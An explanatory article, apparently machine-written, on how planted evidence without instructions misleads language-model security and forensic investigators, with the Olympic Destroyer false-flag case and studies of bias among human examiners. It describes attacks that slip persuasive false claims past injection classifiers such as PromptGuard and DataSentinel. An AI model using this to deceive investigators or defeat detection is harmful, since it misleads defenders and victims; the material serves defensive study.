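# How language models are misled by false evidence that contains no instructions

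## What misleading evidence without instructions is

Security teams and forensic examiners have begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for investigative work. The model reads log files, documents or notes and reports what probably happened. Some of that material may come from the person under investigation, who has a motive to falsify it. Planted evidence is an artifact, such as a log line, a file or a timestamp, that someone made or altered so that an investigator who believes it reaches a false conclusion.

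In prompt injection, the better-known way to attack a language model through what it reads, an attacker places an instruction in a web page or email and the model follows it. Planted evidence can mislead a model without an instruction. For example, an intruder might forge a maintenance record that gives a harmless explanation for a strange login at 3 a.m. The record contains no instructions, but the intruder gains if the investigator accepts the explanation and closes the case.

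The method is much older than language models. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 papers on anti-forensics, the practice of defeating examinations of digital evidence. Falsified or manipulated data was the most common subject, with 42 papers, and the researcher Harris had already included "counterfeiting evidence" as a category in a scheme he proposed in 2006. Forgers have used false evidence both to make a particular false story believable and to make it harder to tell what happened.

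### How a model investigates

An investigation in a security team usually starts with an alert, a short message that a detection program sends when it notices something unusual on a computer or network. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) separates this detection step from investigation, which means deciding whether the alert is real (triage) and then working out from the logs how far an attacker got. A log is a computer's running record of its own activity, for example which program opened which file and which machines it connected to. Most alerts are false and analysts cannot get through them all, so people want a model to look at them first.

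An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as log queries and reading what they return. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a small system of this kind, tested on an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query first counts the events in the network log and lists the most frequent warnings and addresses. A language model receives the alert and this overview, chooses among four ready-made queries, may write one database query of its own, and always adds a keyword search through the plain-text logs. The same model then summarises the results in a second call. In a third call, it receives only that summary and returns one of four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. If the case needs further investigation, it goes through the loop a second and final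 time.

Commercial products do similar work. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that evaluates incoming alerts, runs and refines log searches, and labels each alert a true or false positive, with an explanation. Customers can also use the verdict and its confidence score to determine the next steps of an automated response, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*. If the agent then wrongly labels an alert a false positive, the case could be closed before anyone has looked at the logs.

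In all these systems, the language model takes a single stretch of text as its input. That text contains the operator's directions, the alert, the query results and the contents of every file the agent opened, and only wording and formatting mark where each part came from. In the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, the model call that issues the verdict is even further removed from these sources because it relies on a summary. If the summary repeats a sentence from a log without identifying the source, that call cannot recover it.

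### What an intruder can write

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, consider an attacker who has no password or access to the internal network and can only send traffic to a public server. Even this attacker can write into the defender's log by choosing the web address in a request, the "user agent" text that a browser uses to identify itself, the body of the message, the domain names in lookups, and the usernames in failed logins. The server stores all of this because a security log is meant to record hostile traffic. The server fills in other fields itself, such as the time of arrival.

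Attackers can falsify more evidence once they are inside a system. Someone with administrator rights on a machine can create files there, give programs innocent names, and often add to or edit the logs on its disk, though not copies that the machine has already sent elsewhere. A seized laptop is the extreme case, since the suspect had sole control of everything on it until the police arrived. An investigator therefore needs to know both what each item contains and who could have put it there. Query results usually show only the content, so the reader has to work out who could have put it there.

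### Claims and instructions

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) sorted what an adversary can do to evidence into five techniques. They followed a piece of evidence through an examination and asked what could go wrong at each step for a given "reader", meaning a fixed program, a human examiner or a language model.

| Technique | What happens to the evidence | Form it can take against a language model |
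|---|---|---|
| Destruction | It is gone before any reader reaches it | None of its own |
| Hiding | It exists, but the reader does not find it | Words inside a picture, when the model receives only text |
| Obstruction | The reader finds it but cannot process all of it | More material than the model's input can hold |
| Modification | The reader processes it, and the content misleads | A false claim that the model accepts |
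| Injection | The reader processes it, and the content acts on the reader | An instruction that the model carries out |

Planted evidence is classed as modification. It includes forgeries and genuine material put in a misleading place, such as a real receipt that a suspect leaves where it will support a false alibi. The reader works normally but reaches the wrong answer by believing a false claim. Injection instead takes over what the reader does by giving an instruction that the reader obeys.

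Breitinger and colleagues define the techniques by their effect, so the same content can get a different label depending on who reads it. Suppose a note on a disk says that someone has already checked a certain file and found it irrelevant. A human examiner sees a claim of unknown origin, to be verified or ignored, because people know from the setting that a suspect's files have no authority over them. A model may drop the file as if the examiner had told it to, because it receives the examiner's directions and the suspect's note in the same stretch of text. Database programmers faced a related problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms, and they solved it with queries that send the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Training and guardrails only make a model less likely to obey such text, and a defender cannot tell from the content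 alone whether a model will treat it as a claim or as an instruction. Attackers can also combine the two techniques, as Breitinger and colleagues did in a demonstration where a planted note led a small model to deny that the case files held pictures of rhinoceroses.

"Believed" only loosely describes what happens inside a model. In simulated tasks with tools, *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models can act on false notices that they explicitly distrust, and that merely asking them for a credibility rating changes what they do next. An agent's stated doubt about a record is therefore weak evidence that the record didn't influence its actions.

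### Why filters for instructions miss false claims

Most defences against prompt injection look for instructions. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tells a detection model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then appends the suspect text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has presumably followed an instruction in that text, and the detector raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues train the detection model to be easier to hijack than an ordinary one, which makes the alarm more sensitive. A forged maintenance record contains no instructions, so the model repeats the key and the text passes as clean. Liu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from attacks that insert only data, and they report weaker results when the attacker wants the same task performed with a wrong outcome.

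Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared instructions with misleading evidence in medical records. They took 591 questions from a medical licensing exam and added one passage to the end of each record arguing for a wrong answer. Two kinds of passage instructed the model, and six others tried to persuade it, for instance by citing an invented study or a consensus of specialists. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, switched from the right answer to the attacker's in 99.6% and 98.2% of cases under the two instructing passages, and in 25% to 60% of cases under the persuading ones. Sakib and colleagues then put PromptGuard 2, a classifier that flags injected text, in front of the model. The rate fell to zero for both instructing passages and changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for each of the other six. The average over all eight dropped from 52.2% to 27.5%,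 entirely because the classifier stopped the instructing passages.

DataSentinel did slightly better in the same experiment than its design would suggest. It barely reduced the success of five of the six persuading passages but halved that of the sixth, which presented the wrong answer as the logical conclusion of the case. This may be because a sentence that answers the question outright resembles an order to answer it that way. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports a similar difference in systems that look up documents and feed them to a model. Its detector reliably caught openly injected text, but edits that altered facts in place were nearly undetectable. The study tested only detection, not how often a model would have repeated the altered facts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the difficulty more generally. Once an attack reads like ordinary persuasion,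 catching it means "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

Sakib and colleagues took the records on which a model had followed the planted passage and asked the same model to judge that passage against the patient's findings. It rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of them, so the mistakes were not simply due to ignorance. This is an example of a knowledge conflict, in which what a model learned in training disagrees with its input, or two parts of the input disagree with each other. Sakib and colleagues ran Qwen, their other main model, with its thinking mode off, so the figures do not settle how well a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers, would do.

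They turned the observation into a defence that separates the patient's findings from clinical judgments and tests each judgment against the findings alone. Attack success fell to between 4% and 7%. When they left out the separation and checked the planted text against the whole record, including the planted text itself, the consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. The defence assumes the findings are true, so it does not cover a forged laboratory value. Someone investigating a break-in mostly faces this problem, because log lines are themselves findings and there is no patient to check them against.

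### How much a piece of evidence should count

Probability theory supplies a standard for judging whether an investigator, human or machine, has given a record too much weight. It works with odds. If four alerts of a certain kind are harmless for every one that is an intrusion, the odds of "benign" against "intrusion" are 4 to 1. New evidence changes the odds by a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | benign) / P(evidence | intrusion)

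The prior odds are the odds before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. P(evidence | benign) is the probability of finding this evidence if the alert is harmless, and P(evidence | intrusion) is the probability of finding it if someone broke in. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1 and the evidence should not change the odds. A distractor, which is information that looks as if it might matter but is irrelevant to the question, is an example of such evidence.

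In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 alerts about unusual night-time logins come from intrusions, so the prior probability of intrusion is 20%. The investigator finds a maintenance record covering the time of one login. Such a record exists for 90% of benign logins and, by coincidence, for 5% of intrusions, so it is 18 times as likely to exist for a benign login. Of the 730 alerts with a record, 720 are benign and 10 are intrusions, so finding the record lowers the probability of intrusion to 10/730, or 1.4%.

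Now suppose intruders have learned what investigators look for, and some of them plant a record, so one appears in 50% of intrusions. The ratio drops to 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, and the odds rise only to 7.2 to 1. Of the 820 alerts with a record, 100 are now intrusions, or 12.2%. A team that closes every alert below 5% would close this one under the first set of numbers and keep it open under the second, though the record is identical in both. If intruders planted a record in 90% of their break-ins, the ratio would be 1, and the record would not help distinguish intrusions from other alerts.

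An investigator who answers 1.4% in the second situation has done the arithmetic correctly but used a 5% figure that applies only to intruders who leave the maintenance log alone. The error to be studied in language models is the same one, treating evidence that an adversary can write as if the adversary could not write it. This error is narrower than general credulity. On the benchmark logs of Anand and colleagues, which contained ordinary activity and simulated attacks, models tended to be too suspicious and reported many harmless events as attacks. Under the standard, the record still counts as evidence, since 12.2% is well below 20%.

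A second record does not necessarily help. Suppose the investigator also finds a staff message mentioning the maintenance, with the same 90% and 5% chances of appearing. If the two records arise independently, the probability of intrusion falls below 0.1%. If an intruder who forges one forges both, the pair still appears in about half of all intrusions, and the probability of intrusion is 13.4%, no better than with one record. Adding more readers has the same problem if they all see the same false evidence. When Sakib and colleagues gave cases to a team of agents running on Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack. With an attack, this rose to almost two thirds, because every member had read the same planted passage.

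An agent that stops searching at the maintenance record, or at the message that agrees with it, commits premature closure, meaning it settles on a conclusion before it has enough evidence. A more useful next step is to query a system the intruder probably could not reach, such as a ticketing system with its own passwords, where 5% may still be a fair estimate.

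## Olympic Destroyer: planted clues and the analysts who judged them

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled computers that supported the Games. Security companies obtained copies within days and searched them for clues to who had written the malware, at least one of which the attackers had forged. No language model took part, but the analysts relied on automated tools to compare programs, and they published enough of their reasoning to show who believed which clue and why.

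Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes it as a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On each machine it collected passwords, added them to a list it carried, and used the list to log in to others. It also contained a wiper, a component that overwrote files in shared network folders. After an hour the wiper shut the computer down and left Windows unable to restart. The organisers lost display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets. Kaspersky also examined a server at a nearby ski resort hotel, where the malware had stopped the lifts and gates.

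### Clues that pointed to three countries

Analysts often attribute malware by its resemblance to earlier malware, since programmers reuse their own code. Olympic Destroyer resembled the work of several groups at once. These included Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea whose offshoot Bluenoroff had attacked a bank in Bangladesh, and the Chinese groups APT3 and APT10. It also resembled NotPetya, a destructive program of June 2017 that the British government publicly blamed on Russian military intelligence in the same month as the Olympic attack. Rascagneres and Lee (2018) examined these resemblances in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?*, written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco.

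| Clue in Olympic Destroyer | What it resembled | Weakness of the clue |
|---|---|---|
| It looks for a file named evtchk.txt | Lazarus, which used a file named evtchk.bat in the bank attack | A published report had already given the name |
| Its wiper overwrites only the start of large files | Lazarus | The same report described the routine, so anyone could imitate it |
| It shares 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | The tool derives from Mimikatz, a free program |
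| It creates encryption keys with an unusual function | APT10 | Rascagneres and Lee offered no innocent explanation |
| It contains data structures from a public demonstration of a Windows break-in method, but never uses them | NotPetya | The authors may have set a trap or abandoned a feature |

Intezer, an Israeli company whose software compares new code with known malware, announced the two Chinese links on 12 February. Two days later Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported "many leads but no conclusive attribution" and raised the possibility that someone had mixed the overlaps on purpose to confuse researchers. Press articles then suggested Russia, citing an observation by the security company CrowdStrike that the Russian group Fancy Bear had been stealing passwords in international sport, although CrowdStrike's own head of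 intelligence said that no evidence connected Fancy Bear to the attack. Microsoft's security team announced that the malware used a known break-in method called EternalRomance, and withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Later in the month the *Washington Post* blamed Russian military spies, citing two unnamed American officials.

According to CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution*, companies blamed different countries (Russia, North Korea, Iran and China), mostly after analysing a few samples from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload suspicious files. On 26 February Rascagneres and Lee concluded that the available evidence was contradictory and did not identify a culprit. They also warned that a government could deny a justified accusation by citing an analyst whom the false clues had fooled.

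### How Kaspersky exposed the Rich header

The strongest clue was in the Rich header, a part of the file that analysts rarely examined. Most Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain this short block of data near the start. The linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, records there which compilers and other tools produced the program's parts, in which versions, and how many parts each produced. A program made from three C++ source files, for example, has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three. The header can therefore serve as a fingerprint of a programmer's set-up.

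Kaspersky's automated similarity system found that the header in the Olympic Destroyer wiper was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to the company, clean or malicious. Under the odds rule, a feature that appears only in one group's programs is overwhelming evidence that the group made the program. But this holds only if the linker wrote the header, and whoever releases a program can paste in a header from another file.

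The researchers then decoded the header and compared it with the program that carried it. The entries described a typical program made with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the late 1990s, with 11 parts from its C compiler and three from its C++ compiler. This fitted the Bluenoroff sample perfectly but not the wiper, which referred to a Windows component newer than Visual Studio 6 and began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The standard linker would have recorded the 2010 tools, but the header had no entry for them. The header also listed Visual Studio 6 parts that the wiper did not contain.

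The researchers examined a nearly identical program, built with Visual Studio 2010 from reconstructed source code, to see what the real header should have looked like. Its header listed 58 parts from the C compiler and 14 from the C++ compiler, all 2010 versions. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from Bluenoroff. The check worked because the attackers had changed the header, which was easy to replace, but not the code. If they had built the wiper with Visual Studio 6, this contradiction probably would not have arisen.

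A second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, supported the conclusion. Its header appeared genuine, it lacked the 60-minute delay, and its build time was 10:42:19 GMT. Kaspersky's explanation is that the attackers rebuilt the wiper in a hurry, after the first wave had hit the hotels, and forgot to paste in the false header. Attackers can also falsify build times, and Kaspersky qualified this one with "if true". The build time was 7:42 p.m. in Korea, the same minute American prosecutors later gave for the wiper's launch inside the network of a company that provided IT support to the Games. The prosecutors did not give their source, so the two times may not be independent.

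Kaspersky's two accounts differ slightly on what prompted the check. In one, the match came as a shock, and some researchers rechecked it because Lazarus fit the rest of the case poorly. In the other, it "felt like a false flag from the beginning". In both, the doubt came from outside the header. Lazarus had protected its components with passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123", and the sister of North Korea's leader attended the opening ceremony. An investigator who saw only the result of the automated comparison would have had none of these reasons for doubt. However, laboratory studies of forensic examiners show that such context can also bias a judgment.

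Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) dates Kaspersky's disclosure to 8 March, a month after the attack. The company named no culprit. It noted that the attackers had used two internet services previously used by Sofacy, also known as Fancy Bear, but said someone might be framing Sofacy. It also considered whether Lazarus had forged its own fingerprint as a double bluff, but judged this unlikely because Lazarus had no rational motive for the attack and could not have known whether researchers would be skilled enough to find the forgery.

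### The official attribution and its basis

On 15 October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020), two of the six wrote components of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. In the months before the attack, the group allegedly analysed Lazarus's malware to imitate it. The attack was allegedly retaliation for the International Olympic Committee's decision on 5 December 2017 to bar Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping.

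Several of the alleged links do not depend on the malware's code. One of the officers created fake email accounts to target a company that kept time at the Games, using infrastructure that the group also used in the Olympic Destroyer attack. Shortly after releasing the malware, the group logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects. This kind of evidence is probably harder to fake than a header, because the companies that run the services hold some of the records.

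The grand jury described these acts in detail, often to the minute, without explaining how investigators had learned of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), states that the charges are "merely accusations" and thanks Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco Talos and several foreign governments for their help. Britain also blamed the GRU four days after the indictment. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre put the probability that the GRU unit was responsible at 95% or more, and adds that the unit had tried to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers. Outsiders can't check that figure against the underlying intelligence.

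If the attribution is right, the resemblance to NotPetya was weak evidence, but it pointed to the right people from the start. The key-generating function, for which Rascagneres and Lee had no innocent explanation, pointed to the wrong country. An analyst who dismissed every resemblance as a trick after learning of the forged header would have discarded a correct lead.

### Two kinds of deception

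Military writers distinguish two kinds of deception. The distinction goes back to Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who studied deception for the Central Intelligence Agency around 1980 and reported on that work in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980). Misleading deception makes one false explanation look right, leaving the adversary "very certain and very wrong", as the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks puts it. Ambiguity-increasing deception adds noise or rival leads so that no explanation stands out. Its expected effects include delay and "operational paralysis", according to a US Army manual summarised by the Federation of American Scientists.

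Olympic Destroyer probably combined misleading deception with ambiguity-increasing deception. The forged header was misleading because it pointed to Lazarus alone. The mixture of Chinese, North Korean and Russian resemblances increased ambiguity, whether or not the attackers planted all of them. Some may reflect the reuse of public code.

An invented case with three suspects shows the difference in numbers. Suspect A is the real intruder, and an investigator who has seen only genuine evidence gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are:

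H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. With three suspects, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, at 1.58 bits.

| State of the investigation | A (guilty) | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits |
| After misleading deception | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 bits |
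| After ambiguity-increasing deception | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| After proof that someone forged the clue against B | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.81 bits |

Misleading deception lowers the entropy, making the investigator more certain of a wrong answer, while ambiguity-increasing deception raises it. The odds rule also gives how strong the planted clues must be in each case. To produce the misleading result, the planted evidence has to look 16 times as likely if B is guilty as if A is, and six times as likely if C is guilty as if A is. For the ambiguous result, the factors are only two and six. Creating ambiguity therefore takes weaker forgeries, but it leaves A as likely a suspect as B or C.

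The last row of the table shows what the deceiver risks. If the investigator proves that someone forged the clue against B, and judges B a tenth as likely as A or C to have planted it, B's original probability of 0.30 shrinks to 0.03. Rescaling then raises A's probability to 0.82, higher than before the deception. Kaspersky reasoned similarly when it argued that Lazarus was unlikely to have forged its own fingerprint. If the investigator instead thinks a double bluff is as likely as an ordinary frame-up, the probabilities return to their starting values.

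### What each kind would do to an automated investigator

An agent misled by false evidence writes a confident report with the wrong conclusion, so the common safeguard of passing uncertain cases to a person works badly. If the rule were to escalate any case above 1 bit of uncertainty, the investigator with only genuine evidence would escalate at 1.30 bits, but the misled one would not at 0.92. The same problem arises when customers let the confidence score of Google Cloud's triage agent decide the next automated steps. Human analysts faced a similar problem in 2018, when Intezer's comparison software, Kaspersky's similarity system and Microsoft's internal detection all pointed to the wrong suspect or technique. Kaspersky's researchers caught their system's error only by checking each feature by hand.

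Ambiguity-increasing deception would instead use up the agent's time and reading capacity. The agent of Eilertsen and colleagues can make only a limited number of queries per case, so checking false leads leaves fewer queries for the real one. If the results are too long for the model, it reads only part of them. The likely verdict is "uncertain", which returns the case to the overloaded analysts. That delay may be enough for an intruder who only needs time, since the wiper in Olympic Destroyer took an hour to do its work. Extra leads might also make the agent's reasoning worse. Researchers have tested a simpler form of this by adding irrelevant details to word problems.

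In the medical experiment of Sakib and colleagues, each planted passage argued for a single wrong answer, so their results concern misleading deception. A comparison with ambiguity-increasing deception would have to give the same agent the same case under each kind, and count other failures as well as wrong answers. An agent under ambiguity-increasing deception might never accuse the wrong suspect and still fail, by using up all its queries on false leads or by returning "uncertain" on a case it would otherwise have solved.

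## How forensic examiners and intelligence analysts are led astray

Kaspersky's researchers checked the forged header in Olympic Destroyer partly because of what they knew from outside the file, but outside knowledge can also mislead an examiner. Psychologists use the term contextual bias for cases where irrelevant information changes a judgment. It is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Experiments with examiners and analysts give a human baseline for judging language models.

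### One disk and four background stories

Nina Sunde of the Norwegian Police University College and Itiel Dror of University College London published the first experiment on this in digital forensics in 2021. They gave 53 examiners from eight countries, most of them from Norway, the same copy of an ordinary office computer and told them that someone had leaked confidential information. The examiners worked alone, according to Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*. They had four to five hours to analyse 3 GB of data and write a report, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court*.

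Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces in the file, such as emails, documents and chats, and counted how many each examiner reported. Finding them took only basic skills, yet nobody found all 11. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that about two thirds of the examiners found between five and eight traces, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The results also depended on what the examiners had heard about the suspect. Some had heard a story suggesting she was innocent, which Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* describes as a police belief that someone had framed her.

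| Group | Background story | Traces found |
|---|---|---|
| Innocence | The police thought someone had framed the suspect | Fewest |
| Control | None | More than the innocence group |
| Strong guilt | The suspect had confessed | About as many as the control group |
| Weak guilt | The suspect had sided with the workers in a wage conflict | Most |

A stronger story did not necessarily have a larger effect. A vague hint of a motive made the most difference, while a confession made almost none. Perhaps examiners who hear of a confession think there is little left to prove.

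All the groups had the same file, so the innocence group overlooked traces that were there. This is the result that matters most for planted evidence, because an intruder who forges a harmless explanation wants the investigator to look less hard. But the examiners heard the story from the people who gave them the case, whom they had reason to trust, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a similar claim in the suspect's own files. Counting known traces also measures only omissions. The weak-guilt group missed the fewest, but testing whether suspicion also leads examiners to report things that aren't there would require a disk with nothing incriminating on it.

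Sunde and Dror also measured how well examiners who had heard the same story agreed with each other. On their scale, 0.80 or more is strong agreement and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. Agreement on which traces to report was highest in the strong-guilt group, at 0.51, followed by the innocence group, at 0.44. Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and on the final conclusions.

Some of this disagreement is not error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that there are often several ways to search, so two examiners may find different parts of what is relevant, especially if they have only a few hours. The groups were also small, averaging about 13 people, so a few unusually thorough or careless examiners could have shifted a group's result. The gap between the innocence group and the others is therefore only suggestive,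 but the researchers found poor agreement at every level they examined.

Sunde's later thesis, *Constructing digital evidence*, adds that examiners also change the weight of a trace through the wording of their reports, sometimes presenting it as more credible than the investigation warrants. In an automated workflow, the wording of one model call's summary could have the same effect on another call that judges it.

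### Fingerprints and the Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004 bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people. The FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had no part in the attack. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) reports that the FBI's examiners counted as many as 10 similar minutiae, the small features where a ridge of skin ends or splits. The resemblance was a coincidence, and nobody had planted the print. A second examination missed the mistake, and the Inspector General of the US Justice Department found in 2006 that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification.

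A confirmation can be much weaker evidence when the verifier already knows the first result. Suppose a verifier who doesn't know it confirms 95% of true matches and 5% of false ones. By the odds rule, a confirmation then multiplies the odds of a true match by 19. If the verifier instead knows the first result and simply adopts it half the time, they confirm 97.5% of true matches and 52.5% of false ones, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by less than 2. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to a second model that reads the first model's verdict before checking the logs.

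After the Mayfield case, Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint experts prints that experts had already declared a match, this time with context suggesting that the match was wrong. The experts were likely to change their verdict to "no match" or "cannot decide", according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025). In another experiment, examiners judged prints again after hearing either that the suspect had confessed or that he had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their own earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). Some of these changes may have happened without the added context, because people do not always judge the same print the same way twice.

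Researchers have since looked for the effect beyond fingerprints. DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently when they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary casework. The size depends partly on how ambiguous the evidence is and how expert the examiner is, so an experiment that uses difficult prints may overstate the error rate for clear ones.

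### How a story changes a conclusion

A belief can affect an investigation before anyone weighs the evidence, by influencing where people look. *Justice at Risk?* (2025) gives the example of police who have a suspect and then search almost exclusively for more evidence against that person. They may still give each item the right weight under the odds rule, but their calculation omits the evidence that would have pointed the other way. A model agent can search selectively in the same way each time it chooses its next log query.

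Selective weighing happens when an examiner has evidence for and against a favored hypothesis and gives too much weight to the evidence that supports it. Most early experiments on this used abstract puzzles with a few clues. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) used a task closer to a police or intelligence investigation and found the same bias among professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data* also found it in analysts who interpret measurements from distant sensors, though considering alternative causes in a structured way reduced it. Much of the research on intelligence analysts rests on very small samples, and some researchers argue that accounts of bias in the profession are exaggerated.

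Context can also change what a person sees. Crime scene investigators interpreted a scene differently, and chose different traces to secure, depending on whether they were first told it was a suicide or a violent death. If an examiner records a smudge as a matching feature because of what they were told about the case, they pass it on as an observation, and a later reader cannot remove the influence.

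Sometimes the story of a case changes the evidence itself. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes experiments in which eyewitnesses who heard that a suspect had confessed often changed their line-up choice to match the confession. Other witnesses withdrew true testimony that supported an innocent suspect's alibi. A court would then see the confession and the witness as independent evidence, even though the confession had influenced the witness. Dror uses the term "bias snowball" for bias that grows stronger as parts of an investigation influence one another. The forged maintenance record and its matching staff message are also mistaken for independent evidence, but a forger linked them on purpose.

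### Forgers against examiners

*Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018) reports the closest human test of planted digital evidence. Graduate students received a disk image, a complete copy of a computer's disk, and altered it so that an examiner would conclude that someone had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures from it. The researchers then mixed the forgeries with disk images from computers on which the visit had really happened and asked the students to tell them apart.

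Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, repeated the design with images (copies) of a laptop's working memory. The forgers had to plant traces of a connection to a server that sold illegal drugs. The researchers then used the same images in a timed contest for professionals at a forensics conference. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, asked students to remove the traces of a website visit without making the removal noticeable, and held a second contest with the resulting images.

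| Forger's task | Who judged the images | Forgeries caught | Genuine images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit to a disk | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| The same, using only a program run on the machine | 6 students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Add a network connection to memory | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| The same | 5 professional teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit from a disk | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
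| The same, with clearer instructions | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| The same | 14 professional teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Students caught 16 of the 18 forgeries that added evidence. They did worse at detecting removal in the first student experiment, but its instructions confused them, and the researchers had to change the background story partway through. When the researchers repeated it with clearer instructions, students caught 19 of 21. The professionals' poor results in the removal contest are also hard to interpret, because Schneider and colleagues found that time pressure led some teams to guess, even though wrong answers lost them points. In the earlier contest, the researchers kept only five of the 15 teams, partly to exclude those that were clearly guessing most of the time.

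The forgers' usual mistake was to change one record and leave another that contradicted it. One student changed the times in the laptop's command history but not the start time of the program that had received the commands. Another reversed the two ends of a network connection. A similar contradiction had exposed the forged Rich header. One of the two best teams in the second contest built its own copy of the computer to learn what genuine traces should look like.

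Examiners who missed forgeries had often spent little time on them. One of the two students who accepted a forged memory image spent an hour on it, while successful detections took more than six hours on average. The other was the only participant who had not taken the introductory course. In the contest, teams spent a median of eight seconds on forgeries they missed and about two minutes on those they caught. These times are rough, because teams could work on several images at once, but many of the misses were probably guesses.

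Long examinations caused errors too. The student who judged a genuine disk to be forged in the first experiment had spent more time on the analysis than almost anyone else. He found log entries showing that the computer had stopped synchronising its clock, and took them as proof of forgery. The researchers never learned why the entries were there, but tampering had not caused them. Hösch concluded in his talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain.

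The main limit of these experiments is that the examiners knew there were forgeries. Hösch and Freiling had told the students that the chance of receiving one was 50%. Half of the images in the first contest for professionals, held in 2019, were also forgeries, and the five professional teams were right in 75 of the 83 cases where they called an image forged. If only one seized computer in 100 held forged evidence and examiners made errors at the same rates, then out of 10,000 computers they would correctly identify about 82 forgeries and wrongly call about 860 genuine images forged. Fewer than one accusation in ten would be right. In practice, examiners who expect few forgeries would probably accuse less often and miss more. The experiments show that trained people can find amateur forgeries when asked to look for them, but not how often examiners would look without being asked.

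The forgers were also students. They spent more than 15 hours on average on each memory image, but an intelligence service has more skill and more time. Researchers can't study real cases instead because, as Forensic Focus' *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments* points out, nobody would notice a good forgery.

### Protections and their cost

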